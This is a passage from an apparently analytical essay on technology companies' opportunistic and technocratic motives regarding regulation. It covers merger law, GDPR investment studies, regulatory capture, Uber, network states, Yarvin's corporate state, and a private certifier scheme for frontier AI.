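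The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors, has made this case repeatedly. NVCA (2021) warned that stricter merger law would "elongate the timeline for liquidity", which is the delay in the example above. When the Biden administration drafted new merger guidelines, NVCA (2023) called start-ups the outsourced research departments of established firms, and argued that nobody will fund a start-up without a prospect of selling it. It reported that 71% of venture investors' exits in 2019 were acquisitions, 9% were IPOs and the rest were buyouts.

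Those percentages overstate how much of investors' income comes from takeovers, because a few IPOs are enormous. Broughman and colleagues found that in several years since 2000, IPOs brought in more than 60% of the money. The comparison is rough because buyers disclosed a price in fewer than half of the takeovers.

The threat of a lawsuit grew. Broughman and colleagues counted five takeovers of start-ups that US officials challenged from 2011 to 2019 and 14 from 2020 to 2023. They made the count with ChatGPT and had an assistant check four of the years. The added paperwork is trivial by comparison in a billion-dollar sale. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that its new merger form would take 68 more hours and cost about $40,000 more to complete. Delay and uncertainty are a bigger burden. Adobe and the design software company Figma abandoned a $20 billion merger in December 2023, 15 months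 after they announced it.

Broughman and colleagues use a model to explain why investors can't simply replace a takeover with an IPO. In the model, the two routes pay the same on average but differ from case to case, so investors gain from being able to choose between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover and an IPO would each bring between $40 million and $160 million, that all sums are equally likely, and that the two prices are independent. An investor who can only use an IPO expects $100 million, while one who can take the better of the two offers expects $120 million. A ban on takeovers would therefore destroy a sixth of the expected value.

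The loss shrinks if the start-up is also worth something as a private company. If the investor can always get $100 million without either kind of sale, the expected values are $125 million with takeovers and $115 million without, a loss of 8%. The industry has adapted in roughly this way, with employees increasingly selling their shares while the company stays private and investors moving their holdings into new, longer-lasting funds. Some large companies have also avoided takeovers. Instead of buying Inflection, an AI company, Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid it about $650 million in a licensing deal.

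Some investors have gained from a failed merger. Google offered $23 billion for the security company Wiz in 2024, lost the deal amid antitrust worries, and agreed to pay $32 billion the next year. Figma, whose sale also fell through, held an IPO in 2025 and was worth $67.7 billion after its first day of trading. But early investors usually have to wait six months after an IPO before they can sell. Wiz and Figma are also two of the most successful start-ups of their generation, and an ordinary company whose buyer withdraws may run out of money.

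An investor's interest in takeovers can also conflict with the public's. A large company may pay more for a start-up than anyone else would because it wants to eliminate a future competitor. Network Law Review notes that leaked emails show chief executives of the largest technology companies trying to buy start-ups early for this reason. The extra money goes to the start-up's investors, while customers later face higher prices or worse products. An investor who sincerely believes that takeovers encourage innovation may therefore also be defending a share of a monopolist's profits.

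Some evidence supports the investors' claim that takeovers attract new money. In *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) examined 2,023 American start-ups acquired between 2014 and 2016. They compared venture funding for businesses similar to these start-ups with funding for businesses similar to start-ups that had stayed independent. Average investment in the first group tripled relative to the second, and the result was much the same when the buyer was a giant such as Google or Amazon.

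However, buyers choose promising fields, and statistical matching can't fully remove the effect of that choice. The paper also cites contrary work by Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, who found that investment in similar start-ups fell after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google. They attribute this to a "kill zone", in which customers don't bother to try a newcomer they expect a large company to buy. Jin and Wagman disclose that they have consulted for some of the companies in their data.

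### Large and small companies

The same rule can seriously threaten one company and cost another almost nothing. Suppose a rule costs every company $2 million a year. That is 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year, but only 0.002% of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 billion. The start-up might have to lay off engineers to pay for lawyers.

Many real compliance costs work like this, because a company needs one set of procedures whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. A common example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires public companies to audit their internal controls. Broughman and colleagues cite one estimate that meeting this requirement for the first time cost between $1.5 million and $7.3 million. Critics blamed the act for the fall in small-company IPOs, but most of the evidence suggests that the fall began several years earlier.

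Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that training a leading AI model has a very high fixed cost but serving one more customer costs little, which favours the developer with the most customers. A fixed cost of compliance would add to this advantage. They warn regulators to watch for lobbying that aims to keep newcomers out, but they also want strict quality and safety standards for the most capable models.

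Legislators can avoid much of the advantage that regulation can give incumbents by exempting small companies or making the obligations grow with company size. Europe's Digital Markets Act, for example, applies only to the largest platforms. Whether a rule serves a company's interest therefore depends on how it is written, and an investor who says that a rule will crush start-ups should be able to show which start-ups it covers.

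### Europe's data protection law

The best-known attempt to measure such effects concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. The GDPR requires companies to get informed consent to collect personal data and to let people see, correct and erase it. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

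In *Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied the law's effect on funding by comparing how investment deals changed in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. A worldwide boom or slump would affect both places, so its effect should cancel out in the comparison. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, announced in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) that European ventures made 26.1% fewer deals a month than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

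The pattern fits the opportunistic account's view of costs. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and about 30% for those up to three years old, and it was larger for companies that sold to consumers than for those that sold to businesses. It was much smaller between the law's adoption and its enforcement. Any cause unrelated to the law would have had to drive investors away from Europe in the same months and mainly from the same kinds of company.

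The size of the effect is less certain. The data end less than a year after enforcement began, and the fall was largest in the first six months. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledged that investors might be waiting to see how the law would work.

They also noted that capital moves between continents, so comparing Europe with America can exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose that each has 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but with 90 deals to America's 110, it has fallen 18% relative to America. Their second comparison, with the rest of the world outside the United States, gave similar results, so these moves are less likely to explain the whole effect.

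Later work by largely the same economists made the claim more specific. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors made fewer European deals after May 2018 but partly offset the decline by investing alongside Europeans. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little, in both Europe and the United States, to remove changes that affected all European ventures equally. In the European industries that use a lot of personal data, they found a relative fall of 19.2% in funding rounds with American but no European investors.

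The later figure measures a narrower kind of deal, so it does not correct the earlier one. Together they suggest that GDPR reduced or redirected some investment, especially from distant investors who could not easily judge how a European company would comply. These studies show that an investor in young data companies had a financial reason to oppose the law, but not whether the law was a mistake, because none of them measures what Europeans gained in privacy.

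### When a rule pays

GDPR hurt some technology companies more than others. Companies that deal directly with consumers can ask them for consent more easily than advertising firms that collect data through other people's websites. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) concludes that the law gave companies with direct consumer relationships a strategic advantage. A large platform might therefore have disliked the law but still lost less from it than its rivals.

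The economist George Stigler thought this kind of advantage was the usual purpose of regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that *Law Proofing the Future* quotes. Stigler treated regulation as something industries buy from politicians with votes and money. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. Subsidies are often the least useful of these, because new competitors will enter to share them unless the state prevents it.

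Ordinary citizens don't outvote the industry, because each of them has too little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and hands the money to five companies. Each company gains $20 million and will pay for lobbyists, but fighting the rule isn't worth a consumer's time. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits and farmers wanted high ones, and he found that limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks.

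Stigler accepted that some rules burden the industry they regulate, but thought such rules were exceptional. That claim is too strong for technology, where companies have spent heavily to defeat rules on privacy, labour and competition. His theory is more useful as a warning about who will shape a rule than as a prediction that every rule will be corrupt. Libertarians can cite regulatory capture as a reason to have fewer rules, while incumbents can pursue it as a way to gain an advantage.

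A company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained this strategy in 1983 and called it raising rivals' costs. If the $2 million rule applied to an incumbent with 100 million customers and a start-up with 50,000, it would cost the incumbent 2 cents a customer and the start-up $40, and the start-up would close. If the incumbent could then charge each customer 5 cents more, it would take in an extra $5 million and be $3 million better off. If it could charge only 1 cent more, because other competitors remained, it would lose $1 million and should oppose the rule. Supporting a costly rule therefore makes most commercial sense for an incumbent when the rule would remove the competitors that hold down its prices.

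Legislators rarely pass a rule because a company says it wants less competition. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules can win support, using a story about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists thought drinking was wrong, so they supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the laws kept in force because they profited when their legal competitors had to close.

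Yandle's story shows that people with a moral argument and people with a commercial interest can support the same rule without any agreement between them. It does not show that the Baptists were insincere or that the law was bad. One person or company can also have both motives. Cable (2016), in *Institutionalized Disruption*, writes that a start-up with a reforming mission can be "bootlegger and Baptist all in one". A founder who wants to open up a protected trade may sincerely believe that customers deserve better and also own 20% of the company that will serve them.

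### Uber and the business of changing the law

Some companies cannot make money unless the law changes. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use that term for any business that relies heavily on getting the law changed. They observed that companies such as Uber and Airbnb operated in legal grey areas, tried to become "too big to ban", and then asked their users for political support.

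Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. City and state officials soon ordered it to stop running what they considered an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. By 2013 it had enough passengers that California's regulator created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies, with its own insurance and safety rules, instead of forcing them to become taxi firms.

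If a city refuses to license a service before it launches, hardly anyone will notice. Once 100,000 people use the service every week, a ban takes something away from all of them, and the company can contact them by email. When New York's mayor proposed to limit Uber's growth in 2015, the company changed its app to show customers how long they would wait under the plan and invited them to complain. The city withdrew the proposal within weeks. The app overcame the problem that keeps Stigler's consumers quiet by cutting the time it took to complain from an afternoon to a few seconds.

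The strategy does not always work, at least not immediately. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, although Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city and returned a year later, after the Texas legislature replaced local rules with a statewide law. New York also limited the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, three years after Uber's victory. A company that fails in one city can often try the state, where a local taxi driver has less chance of being heard.

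*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) sees opportunities for democratic feedback in this practice, since people can judge a service better after they have tried it. Taxi owners had used licensing to keep competitors out, and passengers had no comparable lobby. Pollman and Barry agree that the practice can make it easier to take part in politics, but they expect harm where the company's interests differ from the public's. Uber's passengers knew how long they waited for a car but much less about a driver's insurance or income, which the company had no reason to show in the app.

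Uber's conduct could also come from a libertarian belief that taxi licensing is unjust. The rules it accepts afterwards help to distinguish the motives, since a libertarian would want the city to deregulate taxis as well, while a profit-seeker would be content with a special category for its own service. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, found that cities and states mostly ended up with separate systems for taxis and ride-hailing, and that Uber largely got the rules it wanted. This fits the commercial explanation better, although Uber may have settled for the most that legislators would give. Once the new category exists, the company also has a reason to defend it against the next competitor.

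### An explanation that can fit anything

The main weakness of the opportunistic account is that a clever critic can find an interest behind any position. If a company opposes a rule, the critic can say that the rule is expensive. If the company supports the rule, the critic can say that it would hurt rivals more or, if it hurts no rivals, that the company wants a better reputation. If the account can explain every possible position equally well, the position a company actually takes is not evidence for it.

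Antitrust shows how easily self-interest can explain opposing positions. NVCA's opposition to stricter merger law seems obviously self-interested, because investors want to sell companies. Y Combinator's support for rules against the largest platforms seems equally self-interested, because its start-ups need access to those platforms. Both explanations are plausible, but anyone could have come up with them after learning each group's position.

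The evidence does not clearly support either side. Zhang (2023), in *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments*, studied the US Justice Department's decision to close four of its seven regional antitrust offices in 2013 to save money. Zhang followed 10,444 start-ups from 2008 to 2017 and compared those left farther from an office with those whose distance had not changed. If antitrust enforcement only hurt venture investors, funding should have risen in the areas that lost an office.

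Instead, it fell by about $683,000 a year for each affected start-up. The paper's introduction gives the drop as 17%, but $683,000 is about 27% of the average for the whole sample. The affected start-ups also became less likely to be taken over or go public, and the damage was greatest in industries that a few companies dominated. Zhang concludes that without nearby enforcement, incumbents found it easier to abuse their power over newcomers.

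This contradicts NVCA less directly than it appears to, because the closed offices dealt mainly with price-fixing and the exclusion of competitors, and handled mergers only when they had the resources. Venture investors can have an equally strong interest in policing how incumbents behave and in letting them buy start-ups, so "antitrust" is too broad a category for predicting what investors will want.

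Researchers can test the opportunistic explanation by specifying the interest before looking at the position. They need to name the person or company, the rule, the period and a rough sum of money. Suppose a fund expects to make $60 million over the next five years from selling companies to the largest platforms, and only $5 million from companies that depend on those platforms' app stores. The opportunistic explanation would predict that the fund will fight merger control and show little interest in app-store rules. If the fund instead campaigns for open app stores and ignores mergers, the explanation fails in this case. Its defenders may still cite the fund's reputation as an interest, but only if they said in advance how much that reputation was worth.

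## The technocratic explanation: technology companies as organisers of society

Someone can oppose a regulation without disliking power and without expecting to profit from its repeal. Suppose an engineer thinks that her city's transport department sets the traffic lights badly. She may want the department to stop, and want a software company with better data to set them instead. Drivers would still have to obey the lights. On the technocratic account, many technology leaders feel this way about government in general. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

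1. Many social problems, such as congestion, fraud and disease, are things that people can measure and solve.
2. People with technical skill solve them better than legislators, whose main skill is winning elections, or officials, who have to follow slow procedures.
3. Companies give skilled people money, freedom to experiment and quick feedback from users.
4. Regulation lets the less competent group overrule the more competent one.
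5. Technology companies should therefore take over some of this work, or at least write the rules for it.

If a technology company wanted to run a city's traffic lights, a libertarian would ask whether drivers had agreed to this, whereas a technocrat would object only to who controls the lights now. Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among individuals applies to such a company as well as to a government. Technocrats can reply that phones and sensors now collect much of this knowledge. But a sensor can detect two waiting cars without detecting that one driver is late for surgery and the other is going shopping.

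The argument is weakest at its first step. Faster traffic may mean a longer wait for pedestrians. An engineer can calculate how to shorten the wait for drivers or for pedestrians, but can't determine by calculation whose time matters more.

### From Veblen to Silicon Valley

The economist Thorstein Veblen wanted engineers, not businesspeople, to run American industry. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen (1921) argued that managers who judge everything by profit can't tell whether industry is making what people need. He sketched a "soviet", or council, of technicians, in which a small group of engineers and experts on transport and distribution, advised by economists, would allocate power, materials and workers among the main industries. They would also cut duplicated work, above all in shops and wholesaling. He would have barred anyone with business training from positions of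 responsibility. He offered the plan mainly to show how unlikely it was, since engineers were loyal to their employers and the public thought of them as "over-specialized cranks".

*Technocracy 2.0*, by the historian Anton Cebalo in The Brooklyn Rail, describes what became of the idea. Veblen helped found the Technical Alliance, a group that studied waste in industry and broke up by 1921. Howard Scott, a member with few scientific credentials, revived it during the Great Depression and was briefly famous. In January 1933 he gave a rambling speech to 400 bankers, economists and other prominent New Yorkers, and the newspapers soon lost interest. His new organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, wanted to abolish political parties and replace money with energy vouchers. It still had hundreds of thousands of members in the late 1930s, but few were engineers.

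The Brooklyn Rail points out that today's technocrats want to steer capitalism instead of replacing it. This undermines part of Veblen's case. He trusted engineers because they cared more about output than profit, whereas a founder who owns a fifth of the company cares about both. Veblen's rule for membership of the council would have excluded nearly every technology billionaire.

The writer Evgeny Morozov took the word "solutionism" from architecture and applied it to Silicon Valley as an insult. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which Policy Options excerpted, he attacked the habit of treating complicated social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He meant more by the word than a belief in entrepreneurs, because a city planner can have the same habit. But he thought the most passionate solutionists of his time worked in Silicon Valley and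 no longer in city halls and ministries.

Online education was one of Morozov's examples. The start-up Coursera graded students' work by averaging the marks given by five random classmates. This solves the problem of how to mark a huge number of essays cheaply, but it may not solve the problem of how to teach people to think. Morozov cited the president of Williams College, who said that personal contact with professors was the best predictor of students' intellectual success there. Williams is a small and expensive college, so its experience is weak evidence about people whose alternative to an online course is no course. Morozov worried more generally that administrators would choose the cheap solution and then lose interest in the harder reform.

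He agreed that climate change and obesity were urgent, and did not recommend inaction. He criticised solutionists for deciding what the problem is before investigating it, and for sometimes trying to remove an inefficiency that does some good. A legislature that takes six months to debate a bill is inefficient, for instance, but the delay gives people who would lose from the bill time to object.

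### Platforms that make rules

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said that his company was in many ways "more like a government than a traditional company". NextDraft's *Welcome to Zuckerberg* takes the remark from the journalist Franklin Foer. Ezra Klein asked Zuckerberg to explain it in a 2018 Vox interview, *Mark Zuckerberg on Facebook's future, fake news, and Russian mischief*. Zuckerberg answered that when users disagree about whether a post is hate speech or legitimate political speech, somebody has to decide. Facebook had therefore written policies and built a system for applying them, and about 14,000 people were working on security and reviewing posts.

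Zuckerberg told Klein he doubted that people in a Californian office were best placed to set policy for Facebook's more than two billion users. He imagined an independent body, "almost like a Supreme Court", that would hear appeals. In 2020 Facebook set up an Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company but whose policy advice does not. Zuckerberg also said he felt lucky that his voting shares let him resist short-term investors. Klein replied that Facebook holds no election for chief executive. Although Zuckerberg's shares let him put users before profit, they also let him ignore what users want.

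The legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls this kind of power functional sovereignty in the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. A state governs everyone in a territory, while a platform governs one activity, such as shopping or renting rooms, wherever it takes place. Amazon sets the terms for other sellers on its site and settles their disputes with buyers. Pasquale expects companies to take on more of these roles. Airbnb might replace a city's housing regulators, for example, and star ratings on LinkedIn might replace the boards that license workers.

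Pasquale argues that when the state retreats, private companies fill the gap. For example, a shopper with a faulty $40 kettle could go to a small claims court, but the courts are overloaded and many contracts force customers into private arbitration, so she asks Amazon for a refund instead. As more people do this, they depend more on Amazon and have less reason to care whether the courts work. This is a serious problem for libertarians who expect people to be freer when the state retreats. But it is only weak evidence that technology leaders set out to govern, because Amazon needs a refund system to keep its customers, whatever its managers think about the state.

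A company that makes rules for its users may also welcome rules from government. TheBlaze's *Facebook's Zuckerberg wants more government regulation of internet and privacy* describes a 2019 Washington Post article in which Zuckerberg asked for common standards on harmful content. He may have thought that a private company should not set these standards alone. He may also have seen that smaller rivals would have to hire reviewers to meet them, while Facebook already employed thousands.

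### New countries

The investor Balaji Srinivasan wants technology entrepreneurs to found countries. He called the United States obsolete in a 2013 speech at Y Combinator, where he compared it to Microsoft, and later set out a plan in *The Network State* (2022). Unlike the seasteaders, who wanted to begin with new territory in the ocean, Srinivasan begins with an online community. His chapter *On Network States* describes the stages:

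1. A founder gathers people online around a moral idea that the rest of the world rejects. It can be as modest as the belief that sugar is bad.
2. The members learn to act together, and become what he calls a network union.
3. They pool money to buy homes, offices and shops in many countries, and link these places through the internet.
4. They publish a verifiable count of their population, income and property, and use it to persuade an existing government to recognise them as a state.

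Each member signs a "social smart contract", an agreement in software that gives an administrator limited power over the member's digital accounts. If a member misbehaves, the community could hold a digital trial, freeze his deposit and lock him out of its buildings. Until the community wins recognition, it would leave physical crime to the surrounding country's police.

Srinivasan thinks that consent makes a government legitimate and that the procedure for choosing it matters much less. He compares a country to Ford, whose customers don't care how it organises itself and whose employees have agreed to work under its chief executive and can leave. He contrasts a "51% democracy", in which a bare majority can outvote everyone else, with a "100% democracy", in which every resident has chosen to join.

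Srinivasan's argument for network states begins as a libertarian one, but a network state need not have light regulation. One founded on the belief that sugar is bad could ban sugar. The argument is technocratic in the role it gives the founder, whom Srinivasan treats much like the founder of a start-up. He thinks founders sometimes need enough power to make decisions that lack general support, and warns that they can easily give away power that is hard to regain.

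So far the idea has attracted interest but little territory. CoinDesk (2022) named two projects trying to put it into practice, Praxis Society and Afropolitan, and noted that Srinivasan had invested in both. Afropolitan's co-founder said that its online community had reached 200,000 people in less than six months in 2020. That is impressive growth, but joining an online community takes much less commitment than moving house. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took the proposal seriously in *What do I think about network states?* (2022), but asked whether such states would bring enough benefits to justify the excitement and whether they needed cryptocurrency at all.

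Private cities are a less ambitious version, in which a company runs a town under special rules inside an existing country. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025), the journalist Bethany McLean mentioned Próspera, in Honduras, as a sign that the idea was already becoming real. Her co-host, the economist Luigi Zingales, thought it sensible to try out new rules in one city. China had let Shenzhen copy some of Hong Kong's economic freedoms, and extended them to the rest of the country when they worked. But Shenzhen was a public experiment that the national government could copy or stop. Zingales worried that a private city would mainly protect rich people from everyone else, for instance by replacing juries with private arbitration.

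### A state with a chief executive

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, takes the comparison between countries and companies literally. In his theory of neocameralism, as quoted by Econlib, a state is a corporation that owns its territory, and taxes are the rent. Its ownership depends on "stable and exclusive military control", not on a constitution or an election. Shareholders would appoint a chief executive to run the country for profit. *Patchwork* (Moldbug, 2008) describes a world of many such small states, which would have to govern well because unhappy residents could move. To stop the chief executive from seizing power, the shareholders would hold cryptographic codes that could disable the army's weapons.

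Yarvin expected a state run as a profit-making company to produce "libertarian government", because a profitable landlord doesn't harass good tenants. But its chief executive could regulate whatever he liked. Barlow would have rejected the theory's premise that the right to rule rests on force. Yarvin offers Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong as the nearest existing examples, but they are among the best-run places of their kind. A fair test would also include the many autocracies that governed badly.

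Zingales, one critic of the comparison with companies, told Chicago Booth Review that a company is a small planned economy, so someone who believes in markets should not want a whole country to work like one. He added that Italy had already had a successful businessman, Silvio Berlusconi, as prime minister and "was run terribly". This example contradicts Yarvin's claim that an average chief executive would govern better than the politicians, though a single case does not prove much.

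Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* points out that shareholders can amend a company's constitution with a majority of the voting shares in Delaware, or 75% of the votes in Britain. In a country that worked this way, anyone who bought enough shares could abolish the residents' rights. A writer at Outside the Beltway observes that a prime minister with a parliamentary majority can already carry out a coherent plan as chief executive, but still has to face the voters.

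Yarvin has also moved away from the safeguards in his early theory. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* argues that he now uses that theory to make people less afraid of Donald Trump, although Trump has adopted none of the protections the theory relied on. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* describes a 2021 scenario in which a visionary founder of two companies takes over and builds a "startup state". This is closer to ordinary one-man rule than to a patchwork of competing states.

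It is hard to know how many people in the industry agree with him. In 2014 a Google engineer, Justine Tunney, unsuccessfully petitioned the White House to retire all government employees, transfer their authority to the technology industry and make Google's chairman "CEO of America". China Heritage's *Contra Trump* reprints an account of the petition. Peter Thiel's venture firm invested in Yarvin's start-up, but investors often back founders whose politics they don't share. Thiel's interest in Yarvin is better evidence of what one influential circle believes than of what founders in general believe.

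### Partnership with the state

Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, executives at the data company Palantir, want engineers to work for the existing state. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), they complain that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on food delivery and social media. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026), a critical review, quotes their remark that too much capital has gone to satisfying the "capricious and passing needs of late capitalism's hordes". Karp and Zamiska admire the Cold War years, when scientists and engineers saw public service as a natural part of their work, and they want the industry to help with defence and policing again.

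A libertarian would find little to like in this. Hayek and Thierer both defended consumers' freedom to want things that experts consider trivial, while Karp and Zamiska think engineers should have better priorities. They oppose particular regulations that limit what the state may do with technology. They say that people who would deny the police facial recognition or armed drones are putting their own moral comfort ahead of the lives of crime victims. Liberties objects that this reduces a hard question to a choice between technology and dead citizens. A resident might reasonably want the police to solve more murders and also fear that they will use facial recognition to follow protesters.

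The review also disputes the book's history. Large technology companies together hold military contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. Google let one lapse in 2018 after its employees protested, but later sought similar work. Since Palantir sells software to governments, Karp and Zamiska are also recommending their own product. Palantir worked with intelligence agencies in its early years, when many engineers disapproved, which might suggest conviction. But its business has always depended on such customers, so its managers would have taken the same position whether they were motivated by conviction or profit.

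### Private certifiers for AI

A more modest proposal would keep the government's authority but give most of the technical work to private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) applies this approach to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, accepts that these systems bring serious risks and that lawmakers should not simply wait for harm, but he objects to a single government regulator.

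Ball's reasons are partly political. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a central regulator would give all of them one place to lobby. They might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to check AI output. Ball thinks these conflicts are about whose interests matter, not technical facts. Ball therefore wants elected legislators to settle them openly, which is a large concession for anyone with technocratic sympathies.

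He also doubts that an agency could do the work. Government adopts new technology slowly, and Congress may not pay for the staff the agency needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces chip export limits that both parties support, yet it is underfunded and has outdated computers. Companies may also hesitate to share safety information with an agency that could later use it against them.

Lawsuits are the main alternative, and Ball thinks they suit this industry badly. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and victims receive only about half of the money. He adds that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and that AI will have even more uses than the telephone. His scheme would work as follows:

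1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses several competing certifiers.
2. An AI developer may choose one. The certifier publishes standards for safety and security and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdraws its approval.
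5. The commission audits the certifiers too. If it revokes a negligent certifier's licence, every developer that used that certifier loses its protection.

The last rule should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. Suppose that a lenient certifier would save a developer $10 million a year, but that losing protection would cost it $400 million. The developer should choose a stricter one if the chance of revocation is above 2.5% a year. The rule works less well if the commission is reluctant to revoke licences. If one certifier approved all the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, so officials might issue only a warning.

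The certifiers would also need experts, many of whom would come from the companies they inspect. Ball suggests making these experts sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards and limiting their proportion of the staff. He admits that corruption, excessive caution or needless complexity could still spoil the system. Ball took much of the idea from a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and he notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover.

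Victims would bear part of the cost. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, she could sue the fraudster, who may be abroad or penniless, but usually not the developer. She might have lost a case against the developer even without this protection. Ball says lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, for example those below $500 million. In larger cases, the court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

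### Accountability, consent and exit

In *The Despots of Silicon Valley*, Adrienne LaFrance (2024), the executive editor of The Atlantic, calls the industry's dominant ideology "authoritarian technocracy". She argues that a few executives make historic decisions for people who did not elect them and may not share their values. She cites Sam Altman's remark that in a properly functioning world governments would develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), although his company went on developing it. She also thinks Andreessen's description of his enemies as "unelected, and unaccountable" experts who play God with other people's lives fits Andreessen himself.

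Voters don't elect regulators either, as technology leaders can point out, but a president can usually dismiss the head of an agency, Congress can rewrite its powers, and courts can overturn its decisions. A company also has to obey courts and legislatures, so removing regulation weakens one of the main ways the public can hold its managers to account. Other checks may depend on the managers' goodwill. Farrell, Levi and O'Reilly (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg Runs a Nation-state, and He's the King*, note that decades of research show how hard it is to limit a king's powers. A king who sets up a court to review his decisions can often abolish it when it annoys him.

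The reply on consent is stronger, because Facebook users chose to open their accounts, while few citizens chose their country's laws. LaFrance objects that the public has had no say in the systems that now shape its life, and seldom understands them. Her objection is strongest for people who never signed up. If 1,000 members of a network state buy homes in a town of 10,000, their neighbours have not agreed to the higher rents. In *Notes on old religion for new network sovereigns*, Nathan Schneider also gives the neighbours' claim a religious basis, the Catholic teaching that the earth's goods belong to everyone. He prefers communities that people can join but that have no exclusive power over land.

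Srinivasan and Yarvin both rely on exit to prevent abuse, but exit protects people only when leaving is easy. If moving would cost a family $20,000, a private city can leave them up to $20,000 worse off than its competitors would before they go. LPE Project explains that platforms can be hard to leave too, because sellers and shoppers each stay on Amazon to reach the other. Srinivasan concedes in The Network State that most people outside China can't fully avoid Google, so they might want a say in how it operates. He treats this as a special case, but large platforms are the companies that come closest to governing, so the exception covers most of the cases that worry his critics.

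Residents of Yarvin's state could only emigrate, while citizens of a democracy can also vote. Defenders of private government can fairly answer that voting is weak protection too, since one vote almost never decides an election, but it is still a protection that Yarvin's residents would lack.

Technocrats have a stronger case when they point to government's failures. Zingales, a critic of Yarvin's ideas, told Chicago Booth Review that California takes forever to build a house and still doesn't have the high-speed railway it has been working on for about 20 years. LaFrance herself used to oppose regulating social media, and still thinks some European rules threaten press freedom. She changed her mind because she no longer believed the industry's leaders would act in the public interest. She now wants the government to protect children online and break up monopolies, and universities to compete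 with companies in developing new technology.

Axios' *The sovereign state of Facebook* (2019) points out that technology companies also have limited competence in speech, safety and politics, and often get these decisions wrong. Skill in building a social network does not make someone good at judging whether a post will start a riot in Myanmar. A technocrat who takes competence seriously should accept this, and might conclude that the company needs help from people who know the country.

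LaFrance's description of a single "clear and coherent" ideology seems too neat. Srinivasan wants to leave the American state, Karp wants to strengthen it, and Zuckerberg has asked it for rules. Money could also explain much of the conduct she describes, including Altman's. Zingales thinks Andreessen is sincere, but suspects that even the people involved find it hard to separate ideology from financial interest, because people tend to believe whatever suits their interests.

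### Who would write the rules

These proposals have very different consequences for regulation:

| Proposal | Who would make the rules | Attitude to government regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms that govern their users | The company, sometimes with an appeals body | Accept some of it, and may ask for common standards |
| Network states and private cities | The founder or owner, for people who choose to join | Want to escape most existing rules and write their own |
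| Yarvin's corporate state | A chief executive who answers to shareholders | Would abolish today's agencies but put no legal limit on new rules |
| *The Technological Republic* | The existing government, with technology companies as partners | Resists limits on police and military technology |
| Ball's certifiers | Private bodies under a public commission | Supports oversight, but not by a single government regulator |

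None of these proposals would eliminate rules. Network states and private cities come closest to rejecting all existing regulation, but their residents would still live under someone's rules. Zuckerberg and Ball mainly want to change who drafts the rules and who checks that companies follow them.

A technocratic motive can look like an incumbent's attempt to raise its rivals' costs, because both may lead a company to ask for regulation. The two motives should lead to different behaviour when a rule is expensive for the company and gives it no advantage over competitors. A company motivated by profit would oppose that rule whoever wrote it, while a sincerely technocratic company would accept it from a panel of good engineers. The technocratic company might also fight a cheaper rule written by legislators who did not understand the product.

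## Do founders' beliefs go beyond their own interests?

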